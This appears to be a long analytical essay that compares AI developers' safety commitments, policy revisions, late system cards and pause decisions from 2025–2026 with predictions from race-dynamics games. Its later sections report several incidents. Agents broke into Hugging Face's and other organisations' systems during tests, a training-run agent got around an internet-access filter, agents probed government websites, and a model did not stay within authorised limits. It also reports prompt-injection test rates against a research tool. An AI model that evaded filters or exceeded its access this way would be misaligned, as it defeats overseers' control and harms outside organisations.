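An interval of about 60 days between launches is realistic. In April 2025, OpenAI named six launches, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which it had published safety findings. They were about two months apart on average. At that rate, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

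The calculation is fragile, however. The eight-day limit comes from the data, two of the revisions preceded the same release, and a broader definition of "major" would shorten the intervals between releases. The Paris summit deadline gave Google DeepMind another reason to publish in early February 2025. Without that revision, three of five gaps are short. The chance of at least three short gaps is about 2% with releases every 60 days and 12% with releases every 30 days.

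Companies can also have legitimate reasons to revise their rules shortly before a release. While preparing a model, a company may discover that some rules don't work and want the new text in force before the launch. Google DeepMind tightened several rules the day before a release, so a short gap doesn't prove that a company compromised on safety.

A weakened rule is more telling if the next model was the first to benefit from it. Claude Opus 4 was the first model that had to meet ASL-3 security, and o3 was the first major OpenAI model released without persuasion as a tracked category. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies lowered the priority of risks just as AI systems seemed to be approaching them. Anthropic's insider change fits that concern better than OpenAI's removal of persuasion, because no OpenAI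 model is known to have come near the company's old persuasion limit.

### Scoring the redefinitions

The table applies the four questions to the main changes. It has two columns for the form of each change because the third and fourth predictions are both relevant to form.

| Change | Weakened? | Triggered by rivalry? | Secret breach, as in prediction 3? | Cut corner, as in prediction 4? | Predicted timing? |
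|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testing interval | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic, next-level tests | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic, insiders | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, persuasion | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned models | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, thresholds added in 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |

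None of the changes in the table fits the third prediction. The undisclosed lapses of 2024 come closer, but they departed from a rule without changing it, and they were too minor to be strong evidence.

The fourth prediction does better, because the insider change and the reduced testing of fine-tuned models fit it in both form and timing. Each would be a full hit if rivalry turned out to be the cause, but even then it would be only modest evidence for the games. The 2023 policy had warned that ASL-3 security would be a difficult constraint within a year or two, so an informed observer could have expected some weakening of the requirements when the first ASL-3 model was ready. If that observer had put the chance at 30% to 60%, which is a rough guess, the insider change could raise the odds in favour of the games by a factor of at most 3.3 (at 30%) or 1.7 (at 60%).

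The 2013 race model also predicts less safety when rivals are close, but it does not include launch dates. The games therefore deserve more credit for predicting when developers would weaken their commitments than for predicting the weakening itself. Google DeepMind's additions are evidence against both the model and the games, since the company raised its requirements in the same market and the same year.

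## Releases without the promised safety documents

A developer can also leave its policy unchanged and release a model without the safety report it had promised. In 2025, critics accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI of doing this. The missing report was usually a system card or model card, which describes how the developer tested a model, what risks it found and what it did about them.

Deep research is an OpenAI tool that reads web pages for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Customers had been using it for 23 days when OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which shows what outsiders can learn from a system card. OpenAI tested whether malicious instructions hidden in online material could manipulate the tool. The most successful attack worked in 5 of 27 attempts before OpenAI added protections and in 1 of 38 afterwards. An outside tester also used the tool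 to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

### What the companies had promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

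Signatories to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help assess the risks. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information if the harm would outweigh the public benefit.

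Neither text sets a deadline for reports on models. Some of the developers later set deadlines of their own.

| Promise | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Models more powerful than the industry frontier | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A safety framework from each company | The Paris summit, February 2025 |
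| OpenAI, 3 February 2025 | A system card for deep research | When subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan get access |
| xAI, February 2025 | An updated version of its draft framework | Within three months |
| Google, 16 April 2025 | A detailed technical report on Gemini 2.5 | After general release of the 2.5 series |

The scope of the White House promise is also unclear. The July 2023 text covers only new models that exceed the frontier, and it names GPT-4 as part of that frontier. The promise covers nearly every major release of 2025 if the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, but only a model more capable than all existing ones if the frontier moves as models improve. The White House changed the comparison in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the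 new version compares a model with the most advanced one from the same company.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' safety frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would have scored 54%.

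When a developer omits something it usually publishes, it breaks a promise only if its published commitments required that item. Critics in 2025 often did not make this distinction.

### The cases

The table uses OpenAI's own dates for deep research and Google's for its model card. The other dates, except those for xAI's framework, come mainly from press reports. The table also includes GPT-5, a release whose report came out the same day.

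| Release or document | Due or released | Safety document published | Gap in days | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | The card would come with wider access |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with detailed test results on 28 April | 22 (34 for the detailed results) | The release was experimental |
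| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate card planned | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI, finished safety framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 | None known |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025, according to TIME | At least 29 | None known |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | 0 | Not needed |

Four of these five models had a late report or none, but critics had singled out those four, so the share among all releases was probably much lower. According to TIME, OpenAI also published safety reports on launch day for other recent models besides GPT-5. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, written just after the Gemini release, contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had published system cards with their models. Meta published a card for Llama 4 in April 2025, though safety researchers criticised the card as short and lacking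 detail.

### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI first offered deep research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The next day, it added a note to its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), saying that it had tested the underlying model, an early version of o3, and rated it a medium risk. It also promised to publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers. OpenAI did both on 25 February, keeping a promise it had made only after the release.

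Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, was excited to try deep research but sad that it had no system card. The commentary *We're in Deep Research* called the release "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. A limited release puts fewer people at risk and gives a developer time to learn from early use, but deep research was a large advance. It answered 26.6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. OpenAI also ran some further safety tests after the first customers had the tool and before the wider release.

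OpenAI appears to have edited the card after publishing it. The copy on its website is still dated 25 February 2025, but it contains a table of thresholds from the framework that OpenAI adopted in April. Anyone checking what OpenAI originally disclosed would need a copy saved at the time.

OpenAI didn't promise a system card for GPT-4.1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests, but OpenAI didn't release o3 until two days after GPT-4.1.

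OpenAI certainly departed from its usual practice with GPT-4.1. Whether it also broke its White House commitment depends on how the frontier is defined. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the commitment covers GPT-4.1, which was more capable than GPT-4. If the frontier moves as models improve, OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, but a company with one very strong model could then release many slightly weaker ones without reporting on any of them.

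When OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it repeated its explanation. It also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety test results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the parliamentarians' letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

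The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no report because the release was experimental. Google would offer such a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish a model card with the production launch. But days earlier, Google had extended the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and written that it wanted to reach more people "asap".

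According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Google was thus following its usual practice, even if that practice conflicted with its promises. OpenAI departed from its usual practice with GPT-4.1, but may not have broken a promise.

On 16 April, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), where it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quote an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document on specific tests, which showed that the model had made significant progress in areas including hacking but had not yet reached a dangerous level. Google also mentioned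 outside testers but did not name them. It appears to have published the promised technical report in late June.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. The number of signatories later rose to 63. They asked the company to do three things:

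- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- set a timetable for safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. In a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), it added that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". However, Google told TIME that it had given AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, access only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

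PauseAI, which organised the letter, campaigns against the rapid development of AI, so it was not neutral. The letter gives the delay between the release and the model card as a month, but it was 22 days. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' apparent violations but had chosen Google because Google DeepMind is based in London.

The campaigners were more careful in a background document, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which argued that the late report violated the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It accused Google of an explicit violation only for failing to say, even when journalists asked, whether governments had tested the model.

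The second accusation is stronger. Google had promised to explain the role of governments, but it confirmed to TIME that the institute had received the model only five months after the release. On a plain reading, Google did not keep its promise during that time, though it could argue that the Seoul text sets no deadline and that a general account of outside testing would satisfy it.

### xAI's framework and Grok 4

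xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, welcomed the agreement as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

xAI's draft of 10 February 2025 may or may not have met the Paris deadline, because the Seoul text asks for a published framework and does not mention drafts. The company's own three-month deadline leaves much less room for argument. Counting from the first draft, xAI should have published its update by 10 May, and it was 102 days late. Counting from the reissued draft of 20 February, it was 92 days late. This is the clearest broken promise among the cases, because xAI chose both the task and the date.

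xAI released Grok 4, a major model, in July, when its framework for managing the model's risks was still an overdue draft. In late August, TIME reported that the company had not yet released any safety report for Grok 4. The Seoul commitment to report publicly has no deadline, so the missing report is harder to call a breach than the overdue framework.

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

A company can publish a card on time even if it rushed the testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

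Both accounts could be accurate. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, but they are less likely to reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's experience with its three-month testing interval is some reason to doubt that faster testing has no drawbacks. No outsider has published a comparison showing whether OpenAI's shorter tests missed anything.

### An audit of the White House commitments

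Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of whether companies kept their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations, and scored all 16 signatories using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363 of them (76%). The whole team discussed the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

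| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. Only five companies scored above zero, and none scored above 66.7%, so the average could be at most 20.8%.

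A zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. A company may protect its weights well and sensibly keep the details secret, but it can keep a promise of public reporting only by publishing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. OpenAI had the highest overall score but missed two of the seven reporting indicators, those covering its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

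The audit is less useful for judging whether documents were published on time, because its evidence stops a month before the release of deep research and a late document could earn the same point as a prompt one. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies may have published some of the material anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as compliance and require companies to report on what they had done, for example after six months.

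### Legal duties to publish

The companies intended their White House commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The next administration rescinded the AI executive order that followed, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

California has required developers to publish some safety information since January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

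The Act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to develop it. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty just by arguing, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, that it has a better model. A dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro could still arise if a company claimed that an experimental release was not a deployment.

European rules give regulators more information than they give the public. Companies can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signatories send a safety report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office, but must publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks. A model without a public report may therefore have a confidential one.

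A developer that published its report on the day of release in 2025 was keeping a voluntary promise or following a habit, but one that does so in 2026 may be obeying these laws. Better punctuality would therefore not show that competition had become less important.

### Scoring the missing documents

These developers left out the safety documents without rewriting their promises to allow it, so the column on weakening shows whether a developer failed to do something its published commitments required. The second prediction, that firms stress safety in public and neglect it internally, is the most relevant here.

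| Case | Weakened? | Triggered by rivalry? | Neglect inside, as in prediction 2? | Secret breach, as in prediction 3? | Predicted timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, late card | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.1, no card | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, late card | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, silence about government testing | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
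| xAI, late framework | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Grok 4, no report by late August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, shortened testing | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| GPT-5, card on the day | No | No | No | No | No |

The second prediction gets some support, because Google and xAI publicly endorsed safety commitments and then could not show that they had kept them on time. But a late report does not prove that a company neglected testing. OpenAI and Google both said they had tested their models before release, and both eventually published test results, though they clearly neglected to inform the public on time.

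The third prediction fails again in most of these cases, because anyone can see that a report is missing. Google's silence about the AI Security Institute comes closest to a secret breach, because outsiders did not know that the institute had received the model only after the model was public.

The timing column is weak evidence for the games, because a system card accompanies a release and so can only be late around one. Shortened testing is better evidence, because a company could in principle cut its testing at any stage. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI cut it just before its launches, much as company players left safety work until the end. The games did not specifically predict missing documents, because the players had no system cards to withhold.

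Late documents would also have surprised few people. The promises had no penalties and mostly no deadlines, and companies were releasing models every few months. At a rough guess, an informed observer at the end of 2024 might have seen a 60% to 80% chance that at least one of the five developers would be late with a safety document in 2025. The late reports could then raise the odds in favour of the games by a factor of at most 1.7 (at 60%) or 1.25 (at 80%), even if rivalry was the cause.

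## Promises to pause, and decisions to hold back

A developer loses little by publishing a report late, but it can lose a launch by stopping work on a model. In the games, no company gave up a launch at the end. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that in almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay. Many of the players also knew about the dangers of AI from their own work or training, so they can hardly have overlooked the option.

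The fifth prediction, that nobody delays deployment, is about what developers do. Their promises to pause also matter, because they show what a company was prepared to commit to before it knew what it would lose by pausing.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause "scaling" or delay new models whenever it could build models for which it could not yet follow its own safety procedures. Scaling meant any broad increase in a model's abilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

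The promise covered training as well as release, because Anthropic distinguished the danger of using a model from the danger of having it. Someone could steal an unreleased model, or it could escape during internal use. Anthropic therefore had to have its "containment measures", mainly security, in place before it trained a model at the next safety level. A company with excellent filters but poor security would have had to stop training.

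If a test gave warning that a model was approaching the next level, Anthropic had to follow these steps:

1. If the containment measures for that level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and study whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy before continuing.
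4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put the measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, another rule required it to stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses amounted to an emergency.

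Anthropic thought it might well have to pause. If its safety work fell behind, it expected to train a model that just passed the warning test and then stop until the protections were ready. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and to keep its existing models available to business partners during that time.

The promise remained in the next three revisions, at least in outline. Anthropic opened its October 2024 policy with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and repeated the sentence in May 2025. GovAI also traces the commitment through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2.

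However, the rules around the promise became more flexible. By May 2025, if the required protections were not ready, Anthropic had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they were. It could use interim measures, and stronger restrictions if those were not enough. The longer interval between tests also made a pause less likely, since nothing would trigger one until a test detected the danger. Anthropic does not appear to have paused training under any of these versions.

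### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has two sets of safety measures. The first is Anthropic's plan for itself, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second is a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for developers is small for today's dangers and large for later ones. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that level is to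 pursue ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, improve its tests and publish reports, but it does not guarantee that these steps will be enough.

A duty to delay survives in an appendix, in two situations. The first depends on Anthropic holding a lead:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

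Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other situation, described earlier with the competitor clauses, every rival with such a model has strong safety measures.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model in January and clear evidence that its nearest rival is a year behind. Under the lead condition, it must hold the model back until it can argue that the risk is contained. If it learns in June that the rival will catch up in August, it may decide that its lead is gone and go ahead, even if its safeguards are no better than they were in January.

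The condition is also hard to satisfy because rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and the duty does not arise if Anthropic lacks clear evidence about those models. It also does not arise when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which may be the most likely situation.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a pause or delay | A warning from a test, if the next level's protections are not ready | A highly capable model, if Anthropic leads or if all such rivals have strong safety measures |
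| Whether rivals' conduct matters | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, in every case where delay is a duty |
| What ends it | The protections are in place | A strong argument for safety or the loss of the lead; in the other case, matching the rivals |
| Financial preparation for a pause | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Regular public report on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |

The lead condition closely resembles the 2013 race model, in which a leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues expected a self-interested team to behave this way, and Anthropic has written something similar into a safety policy.

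The new policy does make Anthropic explain itself more. In each Risk Report, it must assess the danger that remains after its safeguards and say whether the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside reviewers must examine any report that both covers a highly capable model and omits important information. These reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their comments.

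These rules would expose a bad decision more quickly than the 2023 policy would have, but they do not forbid it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can conclude that its model poses a serious risk, publish that conclusion and continue.

### Later changes to the pause rules

Anthropic amended the new text four times by July 2026, and two of the amendments affect pauses. In April, it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix did not require a pause, a commitment that is nearly impossible to break because it only requires consideration. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification, which seems right, since the February version had not prevented it from pausing voluntarily.

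In July, Anthropic revised the definition of automated AI research, which also determines whether a model counts as highly capable. The February test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but other obstacles have slowed research so much that the overall pace stays the same. In that case, the trend might continue.

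This is a reasonable way to look for a runaway acceleration, but it also means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering the duty to delay. Whether the change weakens the rule depends on how Anthropic would have interpreted the earlier wording.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's general reason was the collective action problem, in which a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. It also cited three more specific difficulties, which it traced to its experience since 2023.

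Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the question, and the result was still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

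Another reason is politics. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and growth.

Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND study of the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND called that standard "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from the national security community. If a company promises to pause until it has such protection, it could have to stop indefinitely.

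The last reason is the most persuasive. Ambiguity alone does not justify dropping the promise, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic had done this in 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. The ambiguity affected Anthropic's efforts to convince other people, but the 2023 promise had not depended on convincing them.

Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of keeping the promise but defining the next levels' safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It thought this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Easy safeguards would also have been harder for outsiders to notice than openly giving up the promise, as Anthropic did.

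Anthropic's executives were more direct about rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

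### Whether Anthropic broke its word

According to thezvi, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some also concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, since they saw little reason to expect other companies to keep such a promise if Anthropic could not.

From the beginning, Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy, and it published the new version by the day it took effect. In that sense, it changed a promise rather than breaching one. But in the 2023 text, Anthropic had said that most changes would be incremental, such as a new safety level or a modified test. The only "substantial loosening" it described was a response to an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the policy substantially while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet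 arisen.

Semafor also quotes a board member who defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the ropes were useful because he would later want to get free. Similarly, a promise to pause is most valuable when a company is under pressure to continue, but under version 3.0 pressure from a close rival can end the duty to delay.

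One reply is that the ropes protected Odysseus's ship whatever other ships did, while a careful developer's promise to stop may protect nobody if a careless one builds the same technology. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a pause by one company would persuade others to slow down, and no company has paused for long enough to provide much evidence.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

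The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made their pledges depend on competitors. The index's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from public documents, research, news reports and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index does not reflect the pauses later that summer.

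| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |

The institute is not a neutral observer, since it organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the questionnaire.

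This background matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the companies' texts. But the evidence differs among the four companies. The institute advised Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back" in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". Its main recommendations for OpenAI and Meta do not mention pauses. It asked OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta to make its thresholds measurable.

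OpenAI still has a strict rule on paper. In 2023, it promised not to develop a model further if the risk remained Critical after safeguards, and it kept a similar rule in April 2025. The competitor clause weakened the promise. Google DeepMind's clause had a similar effect while it lasted.

Meta's first framework called for the company to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold, subject to the comparison with rival models described earlier. Meta replaced that framework in April 2026, and the institute credits it with adding provisions on loss of control. xAI had committed to less in the first place, since its procedures, according to the institute, don't tie crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

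Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which requires the company to weigh the risks against the benefits and defend its conclusion. But version 3.0 no longer rules out such a release.

### Precautions and a delay in 2025

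Companies acted more cautiously in 2025 than the trend in their promises would suggest. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them, and its policy required them in that case. The company later said the policy had pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers for blocking dangerous requests and answers.

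OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a tool that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the July 2025 system card, it treated the tool as High for biological and chemical risk and activated the corresponding safeguards, without definitive evidence that the tool could help a novice cause severe harm. The framework required those safeguards for a High model, but OpenAI chose to apply the rating despite the uncertainty.

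Both developers accepted some drawbacks. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, and tighter security slows down staff. But neither company is known to have postponed its release. The safeguards were ready, so neither had to delay to keep its promise to wait for them.

A less prominent case from the same July comes closer to a real delay. Days before OpenAI was due to release a model with open weights, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would postpone the launch to run further safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. It released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

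OpenAI had some reason to be careful, since the April 2025 framework calls for testing fine-tuned versions of a model whose weights the company will release. But the framework did not prescribe a three-week delay. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's word that safety was the reason for the delay, and a company may prefer that explanation to admitting that a product needs more work.

### Pauses and restricted releases in 2026

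In 2026, developers held back more often, mostly after something had gone wrong. The exception was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered in April only to selected organisations, for defensive work, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, since the thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage by AI systems, but not cyberattacks.

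OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

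At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, so training could continue in the environments that were not paused.

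OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

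Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| Decision | Trigger | Duration | Main cost | Required by the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Ability to exploit software flaws | Open-ended | Sales to the general public | No |
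| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Later training | Unclear |
| Anthropic pauses some environments and outside tests | Follows breaches of three organisations | Several weeks | Slower training and testing | Apparently not |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Agents evading restrictions | No end date given | Most advanced training and testing | Unclear |
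| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within authorised limits | No new date given | A planned launch | Unclear |

None of the decisions came with a published estimate of its financial cost. The last column is uncertain for OpenAI because its framework requires safeguards during development of a Critical model. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, but it did not assign the rating until 1 September, after the first pause had ended. It may have been following the framework early or simply responding to the attack.

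### Whether these are counterexamples

The training pauses do not count against the strict form of the fifth prediction, since only holding back a finished model because it is dangerous does.

| Case | Was the model ready for release? | Was danger the reason for holding it back? | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes | Not held back | No |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Yes | Not held back | No |
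| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Apparently | Yes, according to OpenAI | Probably |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The three training pauses, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Nearly | Largely | Probably |

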